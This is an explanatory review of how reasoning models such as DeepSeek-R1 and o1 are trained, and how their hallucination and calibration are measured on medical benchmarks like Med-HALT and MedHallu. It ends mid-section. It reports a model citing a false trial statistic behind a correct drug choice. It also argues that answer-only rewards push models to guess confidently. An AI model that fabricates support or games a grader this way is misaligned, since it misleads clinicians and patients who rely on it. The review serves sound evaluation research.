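# Hallucination and calibration of reasoning models on medical benchmarks

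## What is measured, and why reasoning training could push it either way

A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1, is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Researchers test these models on medical benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or cases with agreed answers. Many benchmarks measure only how often the model is right, but hallucination and calibration also matter once a doctor or patient acts on the output. A model hallucinates when it presents as fact something that is false or that the source it should rely on does not support. It is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Researchers disagree about whether training a model to reason makes it better or worse on these two measures.

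*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) includes a case in which a model gave a correct answer with a false justification. The model was asked for the best first treatment for a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes who had had a heart attack two years earlier. It looked up one guideline and correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin. It then cited the EMPA-REG OUTCOME trial as showing that the drug class cut major cardiovascular events by 38%, but that figure is the reduction in cardiovascular death alone. The trial's main outcome combined cardiovascular death, non-fatal heart attack and non-fatal stroke. According to the review *Clinical Evidence and Proposed Mechanisms for Cardiovascular and Kidney Benefits*, that outcome occurred in 10.5% of patients on empagliflozin and 12.1% on placebo, a relative reduction of about 14%.

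The model had never retrieved the trial report. A grader who checks only the recommended drugs would give this answer full marks, but a doctor who believed the statistic would overestimate the drug's effect on the combined outcome almost threefold. The model was trained with rewards only for correct final answers, and Chen and colleagues found that unsupported claims became more common during this training.

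### How a reasoning model is made

A model first learns, in pretraining, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example responses, including worked reasoning. Reasoning models differ from other models mainly in the next stage, reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check, such as a math problem with one numerical answer or code that must pass a set of tests.

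*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes this stage in detail. For each question the model writes 16 responses. A rule gives each response a reward $r_i$ for a correct final answer, plus a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. The algorithm then compares each response with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

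Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. The reward is outcome-only, meaning it depends only on whether the final answer is correct, not on how the model reached it.

DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. This produced R1-Zero, whose score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, its responses grew longer and began to include checks, fresh attempts and the word "wait", although the engineers had not explicitly taught it to do any of this. Its text was also hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on thousands of example conversations before reinforcement learning. It then added a second round of fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

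Developers of medical models also use reinforcement learning with rewards that depend mainly on the final answer. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) trains models on clinical calculations and gives a reward of 1 if the final value matches the reference and 0 otherwise. *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (2024) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for an incorrect one, and 0 if the response skips the thinking step.

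Distillation is a cheaper way to produce a model with similar-looking output. A large reasoning model writes out solutions, and developers fine-tune a smaller model to imitate them. DeepSeek's distilled models are ordinary Qwen and Llama models fine-tuned this way. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the Qwen versions learned from about 800,000 samples DeepSeek curated with R1. During that training, no program scored the distilled models' own answers. A medical test of an 8-billion-parameter "R1" distilled model therefore provides evidence about imitating written reasoning, and only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

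### Four things that studies call hallucination

The simplest way to measure hallucination is to count wrong answers. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) treats a drop in accuracy on two sets of short factual questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA, as a rise in hallucination. By that standard, the diabetes answer has no hallucination because the drugs are right. The standard also doesn't distinguish a model that invents an answer from one that admits it doesn't know, since neither response counts as correct.

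Fabrication is a narrower category that covers made-up findings, references, statistics and justifications. The claimed 38% reduction in major events is a fabrication, even though the trial did report that number for a different outcome. This kind of error is harder to catch than an invented trial, because a reader who looks up EMPA-REG OUTCOME will find both the trial and the 38% figure.

Other studies measure whether a given source supports each claim. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and reports, call this source faithfulness and distinguish it from factuality, which is whether the claim is correct. In the diabetes answer, the model stated that the drug's label permits use down to an eGFR (a measure of kidney function) of 20. This roughly matches the label's guidance on cardiovascular use, but the model had retrieved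 no label to support it. Chen and colleagues' "fabrication rate" is the share of claims that either carry no citation or cite a document that does not support them, so it would count this claim and other true statements that lack support.

In the fourth usage, testers ask the model whether a statement written by somebody else is true, and they count it as a hallucination if the model accepts a false one. This tests recognition, and the results may not reflect what the model invents when it writes freely. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) uses both kinds of test, defining its hallucination rate as the share of untruthful answers in one place and as the share of false judgments in another.

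Hallucination is especially hard to measure in medicine because the reference answer can change. Wang, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering*, point out that guidelines evolve and experts disagree, so automated scoring may not settle whether a claim is false. They regard clinician review as the gold standard.

### Calibration, and three numbers for it

Suppose a model gives $N$ answers. Answer $i$ has a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1, and $z_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $c$, a fraction $c$ of the answers given at that level are right.

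Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into $B$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size $n_b$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

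AUROC measures discrimination, meaning how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, with confidences $c^{+}$ and $c^{-}$:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a model answers ten medical questions. It gives five answers at 90% confidence and gets four right, and gives the other five at 60% and gets two right. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.1 in the upper bin and 0.2 in the lower, so ECE is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.15$. The squared differences between each answer's confidence and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) add up to 2.25, so the Brier score, their mean, is 0.225. Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie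 in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2. Ties count as half, so AUROC is $(12 + 5)/24 \approx 0.71$.

If another model gives the same ten answers with 60% confidence in each, its confidence equals its accuracy, because six of the ten are correct.

| Measure | Confidence of 90% or 60% | Constant confidence of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.225 | 0.240 |
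| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The second model has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help a doctor decide which answers to doubt. A doctor with time to recheck five answers could find three of the first model's four errors by checking the five answers it gave with 60% confidence. With the second model, the doctor would have to pick at random. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), a study of confidence in reasoning models, reports all three measures for this reason. ECE also ignores the direction of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a model that is underconfident by ten points scores the same as one that is overconfident by ten, even though these are different problems in a clinic.

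Everything above assumes that a model's confidence can be measured, which researchers do in three ways. First, they can use the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, such as the letter C in a multiple-choice question. Some providers don't give access to these probabilities, and the method works poorly for reasoning models because once the chain of thought has concluded that the answer is C, the probability of the letter C is near 1 whether or not the conclusion is sound. Second, they can ask the same question many times and use the share of samples that agree. This doesn't require access to token probabilities, but it takes a separate run for each sample, and an error that the model repeats every time is measured as full confidence. Third, they can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

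Stated confidence is the easiest of these measures to collect, and it tends to cluster near the top of the scale. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per mathematics question from three open models, and fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below one half. Wrong answers showed the same clustering. Finlay and colleagues point out that confidence stated before the chain of thought can only estimate the chance of solving the question, whereas confidence stated afterwards concerns one particular answer. Two studies that both report an ECE for "the model's confidence" may therefore have measured different quantities.

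### Why reasoning might help

A chain of thought lets a model work out answers it cannot produce in one step. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives the deliberately trivial example of counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Many medical tasks also take several steps, such as adjusting a dose for kidney function or adding up a risk score, and a model that writes out the steps can also catch and correct a mistake.

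Longer reasoning can also help with plain recall. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which giving the same model more computation led it to recall more correct facts. In the same study, chains of thought that contained a wrong fact ended in wrong answers more often. This second result is only a correlation, since hard questions could cause both the wrong fact and the wrong answer.

Reasoning can recover only some of the facts a model needs. Kalai and colleagues show that for arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from one another, the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The event rate in one arm of a trial is closer to a birthday than to the number of letters in a word, which a model can work out by reasoning. A model must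 either have learned the event rate in training or look it up, because it can't deduce it.

### Why the reward might favour guessing

The opposing argument starts from how training and tests score answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, including abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that the information does not settle the question. If the model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for guessing is $p$, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. For example, a model with a 30% chance of naming the right drug would average 0.3 points by naming it and 0 by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used general benchmarks and found that nine use this all-or-nothing scoring, with no credit for "I don't know".

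They propose a penalty for errors. Tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering becomes

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. At $t = 0.5$ the penalty is 1 point, and the 30% guess now has an expected score of $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$, so abstention is the better choice. At $t = 0.9$ the penalty is 9 points.

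The rewards used in reinforcement learning have no such term. Under the HuatuoGPT-o1 scheme, a guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p + 0.1(1-p)$, or 0.37 at $p = 0.3$. An "I don't know" that follows proper thinking would presumably count as incorrect and earn 0.1. DeepSeek's group comparison penalizes abstentions as much as wrong answers. If one response in a group of 16 is right by luck, its $A_i$ is about 3.9, and every other response gets about −0.26, whether it is an error or an abstention. Over many questions, always giving an answer earns more reward than abstaining when unsure.

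An outcome-only reward constrains calibration even less, because it does not depend on confidence at all. A model that reports 95% confidence in every answer gets the same reward as a well-calibrated model that gives the same answers. Kalai and colleagues reprint older plots from OpenAI, which show that GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 was not a reasoning model, so the plots show that reinforcement learning can disturb calibration, but not what reasoning training does to it.

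Evidence from outside medicine gives the argument some support. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning made models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions, and that including unanswerable math problems in the training reduced this effect. This suggests that the problem comes from what training rewards and is not an inevitable result of long reasoning.

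Results on factual questions conflict. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, all four models trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning became more accurate on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, while models trained with only one of the two tended to get worse. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* reports sharply higher hallucination rates on three other benchmarks after either reinforcement learning or distillation. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, finds growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but says the effect of the full training sequence is still debated.

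In DeepSeek's own figures, whether reasoning training appears to help or hurt factual accuracy depends on which two neighbouring checkpoints are compared. During its development, R1 answered 17.8% of SimpleQA correctly after the initial fine-tuning, 28.2% after reinforcement learning, 24.9% after the second fine-tuning, and 30.1% after the final reinforcement learning.

### Why a fair test needs a matched pair

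A reasoning model usually also differs from other models in size, age, training data, and answer length. If o1 fabricates less than an older model, reasoning may not be the cause. A fair test needs a matched pair, meaning two models, or two settings of one model, that are as alike as possible except in reasoning. The non-reasoning baseline is the one without reasoning training, or with reasoning switched off.

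Some models let the user turn the chain of thought on or off. Comparing the two settings isolates the effect of thinking while answering, because the training, including any guessing habits it instilled, is the same in both. To test the training itself, researchers must start with two copies of the same base model and give only one of them the reasoning stage. Few groups outside the large laboratories can afford to do that at scale, so most compare related models that have already been released, such as DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which share a base model but also differ in their fine-tuning data.

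Answer length can distort a comparison even between two well-matched models. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, an answer with ten claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one falsehood, and an answer with thirty claims has a 45% chance. If one model writes longer answers, a larger share of them will contain errors even when its error rate per claim is the same. Willingness to answer also distorts results, because a model that declines hard questions is left with an easier set.

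Yu and colleagues turned these requirements into a formal criterion. A study passes if one specified change raises reasoning ability and lowers factual reliability, each by a meaningful margin, on the same questions and under the same evaluator, with everything else held fixed. They checked 58 sources, and none passed. One close case compared Qwen3 with its thinking mode on and off. Accuracy rose overall while some right answers turned wrong, but the prompts and sampling settings had also changed. Yu and colleagues note that failing the criterion leaves the trade-off unresolved and does not show that reasoning is harmless.

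## Med-HALT and the MIT-led comparison of general and medical models

*Med-HALT* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2023) introduced the first benchmark for medical hallucination before reasoning models existed, and tested models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. In March 2025, a group led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted results on the same benchmark for o1-preview, DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models. The group concluded that safety in medicine comes more from the ability to reason than from medical training. The study found large differences between models, but few of the models form matched pairs, and flaws in Med-HALT affect how to interpret the scores.

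### What the seven tests ask

Three of Med-HALT's seven tests concern reasoning. Two of these reuse 18,866 multiple-choice questions from medical exams in India, Spain, Taiwan and the United States. In one question, the options for the main cause of mitral stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, are congenital disease, rheumatic disease (the correct answer), coronary heart disease and infectious disease.

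In the false confidence test, the prompt presents a randomly chosen option as the correct answer. The model has to judge whether that option is right and explain why the others are wrong. Despite the test's name, the model never states how confident it is, so the test measures whether the model resists a suggestion but doesn't measure calibration.

The none-of-the-above test replaces the correct answer, rheumatic disease, with "None of the above". A model that can identify the cause should detect that it is missing. Choosing the closest remaining option instead might lead a model to infectious disease, since rheumatic fever follows an infection. "None of the above" is always the right answer, so a model that always picked it would score 100%.

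The fake questions test has the same weakness. The model has to recognise that 1,858 medical questions make no sense. Human experts wrote some of the questions and GPT-3.5 generated the rest. Because none are genuine, a model that dismisses every question gets full marks.

The other four tests concern memory and use 4,916 records from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. The model receives one piece of a record and has to supply another:

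| Given | Asked for |
|---|---|
| Abstract | PubMed link |
| Title | PubMed link |
| PubMed ID number | Title |
| PubMed link | Title |

According to *Gemini Goes to Med School* (2024), which ran Med-HALT on Google's Gemini, the ID-number questions test whether a model abstains or invents a reference when it can't recall the right one. The title that belongs to an ID number is an arbitrary fact, like the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' argument, so a model can't work it out by reasoning. If reasoning training improves the results, it will mostly do so by making the model more likely to abstain when it can't recall the answer.

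### A penalty that does not deter guessing

Med-HALT reports accuracy and a "pointwise score", which gives 1 point for a right answer and takes off a quarter of a point for a wrong one. With $N$ questions and accuracy $a$, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i = a - 0.25\,(1-a), \qquad s_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{right} \\ -0.25 & \text{wrong} \end{cases}$$

A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right earns 70 points and loses 7.5, so its score is 0.625.

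Pal and colleagues took the quarter-point penalty for wrong answers from medical exams, where it is meant to discourage guessing. The penalty is too small to do so with four options, because a blind guess scores $0.25 \times 1 - 0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.0625$ on average, which is above zero. The average falls to zero only with five options. In the scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose, a quarter-point penalty corresponds to a threshold of $t = 0.2$, meaning that the model should answer whenever it is more than 20% confident. That threshold is lower than most doctors would accept for a drug recommendation.

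Med-HALT's formula has only two cases, right and wrong, so an answer of "I don't know" loses a quarter of a point, just as an error does. Exams with negative marking give zero for a blank, which can make it better to leave a question blank than to guess. Under Med-HALT's formula, as under all-or-nothing scoring, a model does better on average by guessing. The formula simplifies to $S = 1.25a - 0.25$, where $a$ is accuracy, so it ranks models exactly as accuracy does and adds no information about how they behave when unsure.

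Pal and colleagues published scores on a different scale from the average defined by the formula. On the false confidence test, Llama-2 70B has 42.21% accuracy, which gives an average of about 0.28, but its published score is 52.37, its total points divided by 100. On the none-of-the-above test, the same model has 77.53% accuracy, which implies a published score of about 135.7. The score given is 188.66, which the model could reach only by answering all 18,866 questions correctly. The accuracy figures are therefore safer to use.

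### What the 2023 results can and cannot show

| Model | False confidence | None of the above | Fake questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 42.21% | 77.53% | 97.26% |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 13.34% | 14.96% | 5.49% |
| Falcon 40B | 18.66% | 58.72% | 99.89% |
| Text-Davinci | 16.76% | 63.89% | 82.72% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.15% | 27.64% | 71.64% |

Pal and colleagues judged that no model was acceptably accurate on the false confidence test. They took Falcon's score of 99.89% on fake questions as evidence that it could tell real questions from fake ones, but the test contained only fake questions, so it cannot show this.

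The two Llama rows compare a base model with its chat version, which was further trained with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (training towards answers that people prefer). Neither step teaches long chains of thought, but the comparison shows how much later training can change results on this benchmark. Formatting explains some of the drop. Pal and colleagues could not parse 41.1% of the chat model's outputs on the false confidence test or 24.9% on none-of-the-above, and they counted these as failures. On fake questions they could parse every output, and accuracy still fell from 97% to 5%. The chat model may have learned to answer whatever users ask, or the base model may have been dismissing every question, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

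The memory results are stranger, and they are poor evidence about what the models remember or make up. Falcon 40B has an accuracy of 40.46% on three of the four tests, and MPT 7B, a model about a sixth of its size, has exactly 40.46% on one of them. Two such different models are unlikely to remember exactly the same number of papers. Falcon also scored 40.46% when asked for a paper's title from its PubMed ID number but 0.06% when asked for it from the PubMed link, even though the link contains that number. One possible explanation is that some default response, such as saying that the paper doesn't exist, counted as correct on a fixed share of the items.

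Accuracy also depended on the prompt. On a sample of the questions, GPT-3.5 scored only 7.31% when the prompt contained no worked examples. Adding examples raised its accuracy, with little further gain after the third. GPT-3.5 did not learn any medicine from three examples, so Med-HALT partly measures whether a model has understood the task. This matters for any study that uses Med-HALT to compare prompting methods.

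### The first version of the MIT-led study

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, define medical hallucination broadly, as any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content. On Med-HALT this comes down to wrong answers. The first version of their paper compares three groups of models:

- reasoning models: o1-preview, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Thinking
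- general models without reasoning training: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Flash
- medical models: PMC-LLaMA, AlpaCare-13B and MedAlpaca-13B, all of which are versions of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned on medical papers or medical questions

Each model answered under five prompting methods. The baseline prompt contained only the question. A second method added a system prompt telling the model to act as a medical expert and not to make things up. Chain-of-thought prompting added the phrase "Let's think step by step." The last two methods supplied outside information, one from a medical knowledge graph through a tool called MedRAG and the other from a Google search.

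Kim and colleagues scored the answers with Med-HALT's pointwise score and a similarity score of their own. To compute the similarity score, they used a medical text-embedding model to convert the question, the correct answer and the model's output into vectors, then averaged the output's closeness to the correct answer and to the question. This is a weak measure of truth, because an output can get closer to the question by repeating its wording, and a false sentence about the right disease may be close to the correct answer. Kim and colleagues found that models with high similarity scores hallucinated less, and they attribute this to a deeper understanding of medical concepts. However, fluent models that stay on topic could produce the same correlation.

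Gemini 2.0 Thinking did best. DeepSeek-R1, o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash were also near the top, while PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca hallucinated around 60% of the time. Chain-of-thought prompting helped most models, and the system prompt often helped further. Search noticeably helped Gemini 2.0 Thinking but helped DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini less.

Gemini 2.0 Flash has no reasoning training but still ranks among the leaders, which weakens the idea that such training is what matters. It and Gemini 2.0 Thinking are the closest thing to a matched pair in the study. The thinking model scored higher, which is some evidence that reasoning helps, but it comes from a single pair on a benchmark that scores wrong answers and admissions of ignorance the same.

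### The revised figures

Kim and colleagues later revised the study, and the new abstract covers 11 models on seven tasks. The median share of hallucination-free answers was 76.6% for general models and 51.3% for medical ones, so the typical medical model hallucinated about twice as often. Chain-of-thought prompting reduced hallucination in 86.4% of the comparisons. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of hallucination-free answers from 87.6% to over 97%.

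The review *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) presents the gap between general and medical models, 76.6% versus 51.3%, as its most counterintuitive finding. It suggests that fine-tuning on narrow clinical texts gives a model strong expectations about what it will see, while models with broader training "maintain better uncertainty calibration". That may be true, but the two percentages come from counting answers, without measuring confidence, so they cannot support a claim about calibration.

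The review also argues that the gap does not reflect general performance, because medical models scored 88.7% on general performance and general models 85.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This argument is hard to apply to the first version of Kim and colleagues' study, because its medical models were small and built on a 2023 base, and one would expect them to do worse than GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 at nearly everything.

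### Physicians' annotations of 20 case records

Multiple-choice questions are a poor test of what a model invents when it writes freely. To study this, Kim and colleagues took 20 Massachusetts General Hospital case records published in *The New England Journal of Medicine* between 2000 and 2018. They gave five models three tasks on each case: put the events in chronological order, explain the laboratory results, and suggest possible diagnoses. Seven annotators with medical degrees or equivalent expertise marked hallucinations in the responses, assigned each to a type, and rated its risk from 0 (none) to 5 (catastrophic). In one response, for example, they marked as inaccurate the claim that a patient had an irregular pulse in the emergency department.

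| Model | Order of events | Laboratory results | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.25% | 2.25% | 1.0% or 2.25% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 18.7% | 22.0% |

The fifth model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had rates of 5.0% on the order of events and 12.3% on laboratory results.

The table gives little reason to think that reasoning training explains why some models hallucinated less than GPT-4o. o1 was the only reasoning model in this part of the study, and two models without reasoning training also did much better than GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well as o1, since the difference between 0.25% and 0.5% is far too small to matter in a study of 20 cases. Gemini 2.0 Flash was much closer to o1 than to GPT-4o. Comparing only o1 and GPT-4o, both from OpenAI, would suggest that reasoning training nearly eliminates hallucination,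 but the table mainly shows that GPT-4o did badly.

The reported rates are uncertain. Kim and colleagues write that GPT-4o's rate on diagnosis, 22.0%, was "marginally lower" than Gemini 2.0 Flash's 2.25%, which is impossible. They acknowledge a possible discrepancy between their output logs and their chart, and shortly afterwards give Gemini's rate as 1.0%. It is also unclear what the percentages are a share of. If one of 20 responses contained a hallucination, the rate would be 5%, so a rate of 0.25% must refer to a smaller unit, such as a sentence or a claim. In that case the rates do not show how many responses contained an error, because that also depends on how long the responses were.

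The annotators often disagreed. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with an index similar to Jaccard's, which divides the labels that two annotators share by all the labels that either of them used:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Average agreement was 0.272 on the type of hallucination and 0.347 on the level of risk. Two doctors would score about 0.27 if each applied seven labels to a response and agreed on three, because they would have used 11 different labels in total ($3/11 \approx 0.27$). Kim and colleagues call this moderate agreement, which overstates it.

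One example shows why the annotators disagreed. GPT-4o wrote a timeline for a patient with weakness, bruising and loose teeth. One annotator objected that it left out a gastric bypass operation six years earlier, which was crucial to the diagnosis. Another said that it did not account for the timing of two visits to the doctor but was otherwise accurate. A third said that it placed findings from the clinic and the emergency department at the wrong times. Only the third complaint clearly describes a false statement. Leaving out the operation could harm the patient, but a study that counts omissions as hallucinations measures more than fabrication.

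The annotators also appear to have known which model they were judging, because the annotation tool had them select it by name. Doctors who expected o1 to be careful might have read its responses less critically. This possible bias and the low agreement are unlikely to explain the large gap between GPT-4o and the best models, but they make it impossible to rank o1 against Claude.

Kim and colleagues were surprised that the models did better on diagnosis than on ordering events, and suggest that the models are better at recognising patterns than at extracting details. Some models may also have seen the cases before, since the journal published them with their final diagnoses years before these models existed. A model could then get the diagnosis right partly from memory, while ordering events depends more on the details in the prompt.

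The study also surveyed 75 doctors, researchers and other professionals from September to December 2024. Of these, 37 said they had encountered hallucinations, most often in literature reviews, and 51 said they checked outputs against other sources. The survey can't be used to estimate how often models hallucinate, because it didn't count correct outputs or errors that users missed. It does suggest that many users catch some errors before acting on them, which the benchmark scores don't take into account.

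### Does safety come from reasoning?

Kim and colleagues conclude that medical training does little to prevent hallucination and that reasoning does a lot. They base the first claim on a comparison of medical models with newer, much larger general models. Measuring the effect of medical training requires comparing a medical model with its own base model, and the first version of the study did not include the original LLaMA.

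Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with newer models in *Medmarks*. They ran 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks, including Med-HALT's false confidence and none-of-the-above tests. They left out most older medical models as "severely outdated", but the medical models they did include usually did better than the models they were built from. Google's MedGemma 27B, for instance, had a mean win rate (a measure of how often a model outscores the others) of 0.502 on the benchmarks with checkable answers, compared with 0.461 for Gemma 3 27B. For the 4-billion-parameter versions, the rates were 0.378 and 0.321. These figures measure general medical accuracy, so a model could improve on them while fabricating more. But they make it unlikely that medical training in itself caused the poor results of PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca.

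The comparison between medical and general systems has since moved to commercial products. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a heated debate over a study in which general frontier models outperformed OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. Because that debate concerns finished products, it also doesn't settle how medical training affects a given model.

The claim about reasoning has better support because the prompting experiments compare each model with itself, so size and age can't explain any drop in errors when a model is told to think step by step. But these experiments only test the effect of an instruction. Reasoning training could still teach a model to guess.

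The instruction may also do more than start a chain of thought. The baseline prompt in the first version contained only the question, and Pal and colleagues had already found that GPT-3.5's accuracy depended heavily on how much information about the task the prompt contained. A system prompt with no request to reason also helped. The result for Gemini 2.5 Pro is especially hard to interpret because, as a reasoning model, it thinks before answering anyway. Its improvement to over 97% shows that the added words had an effect beyond its trained reasoning, but they may have led to more careful thinking or just to answers that were easier to score.

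Warner and colleagues provide a cleaner test with OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, because users can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high without changing the model. More effort improved results on every dataset except PubMedQA, which asks questions about research abstracts, and Med-HALT's none-of-the-above test. Both models also wrote more on questions they got wrong. Since more effort raised accuracy overall, Warner and colleagues think hard questions led to the longer reasoning.

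Warner and colleagues also compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions from the same model families. The reasoning versions usually did better, but in Mistral's Ministral family they did worse on almost all datasets, sometimes by a wide margin. Warner and colleagues could not determine why. Possible causes include too little reasoning training and differences in the other training data.

The exception on the none-of-the-above test matters more for hallucination than the average improvement does. An ordinary exam question has a right option, and more thinking gives the model more chances to find it. The none-of-the-above test requires the model to reject every specific answer, and extra thinking did not reliably help. Long reasoning might even help a model justify a wrong option, although the results do not show whether this happened. Doctors face a similar problem when a patient's disease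 is not among the suspected diagnoses.

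## MedHallu: recognising a false medical answer

Med-HALT's none-of-the-above test checks, among other things, whether a model can reject a plausible wrong answer. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests only this ability. It gives a model a medical question and one answer, and the model returns 1 if the answer is hallucinated and 0 if it is factual. Another model wrote the false answers in advance, so the test measures whether a model recognises a false answer, not how often it produces one.

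A model might correctly reject a made-up trial result when asked about it, yet produce one when writing freely, because accuracy in free writing also depends on whether the model abstains when it lacks the information. Detection still matters, since a hospital could use one model to check another's output, and a reasoning model needs a similar skill to catch errors in its own chain of thought.

### Where the false answers come from

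The 10,000 questions come from PubMedQA, a set of research questions based on PubMed abstracts. Experts labelled 1,000 of them, and the other 9,000 come from a larger machine-labelled portion. Pandit and colleagues produced a false answer to each question in four steps:

1. Qwen2.5-14B, a general model without reasoning training, read the question, the true answer and the abstract, then wrote a false answer of about the same length as the true one.
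2. Three small non-reasoning models (GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B) saw both answers without the abstract and picked the one that looked more factual. The false answer passed if at least one of them picked it.
3. Another model checked that the two answers did not mean the same thing.
4. If an answer failed either check, Qwen2.5-14B tried again with feedback from GPT-4o mini. If every attempt failed, Pandit and colleagues used the one most similar to the true answer and labelled it easy.

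MedHallu rates a false answer as easy if it fooled one of the three models, medium if it fooled two, and hard if it fooled all three.

Qwen2.5-14B could generate four kinds of error. Its answers misread the question in 76% of items and fabricate evidence in about 0.5%, or roughly 50 items. The rest are incomplete or get a biological mechanism wrong. MedHallu therefore contains very few errors like the false 38% statistic in the diabetes case. Pandit and colleagues report that a small Qwen model detected 76.6% of the fabrications but only 54% of the incomplete answers, and conclude that fabrication is easier to spot. With only about 50 fabrications, the 76.6% figure has a margin of error of about 12 points.

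The check in step 3 lets some true statements through as hallucinations. It estimates how strongly the false answer $H$ implies the true answer $G$, and the reverse, and takes the smaller value:

$$E(H,G) = \min\bigl(\mathrm{NLI}(H \to G),\ \mathrm{NLI}(G \to H)\bigr) < 0.75$$

An answer passes if the implication fails in at least one direction. Pandit and colleagues give "Penicillin kills bacteria" as an example of an incomplete answer to how penicillin treats strep throat. The statement is true, but it would pass because it doesn't imply the full answer, even though the full answer would imply it. The detection prompt tells models to count incomplete answers as hallucinated, but a model can still lose points for accepting a true statement.

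Other items depend on the findings of a single paper. One hard item asks whether visual loss from amblyopia (lazy eye) is permanent. The answer labelled as hallucinated is that the loss is permanent unless treated in childhood, which is close to the traditional teaching. According to the abstract, some older people regained vision in the weak eye after losing it in the good one. A model that hasn't seen the abstract can't work out this finding by reasoning.

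### A distilled reasoning model against Llama

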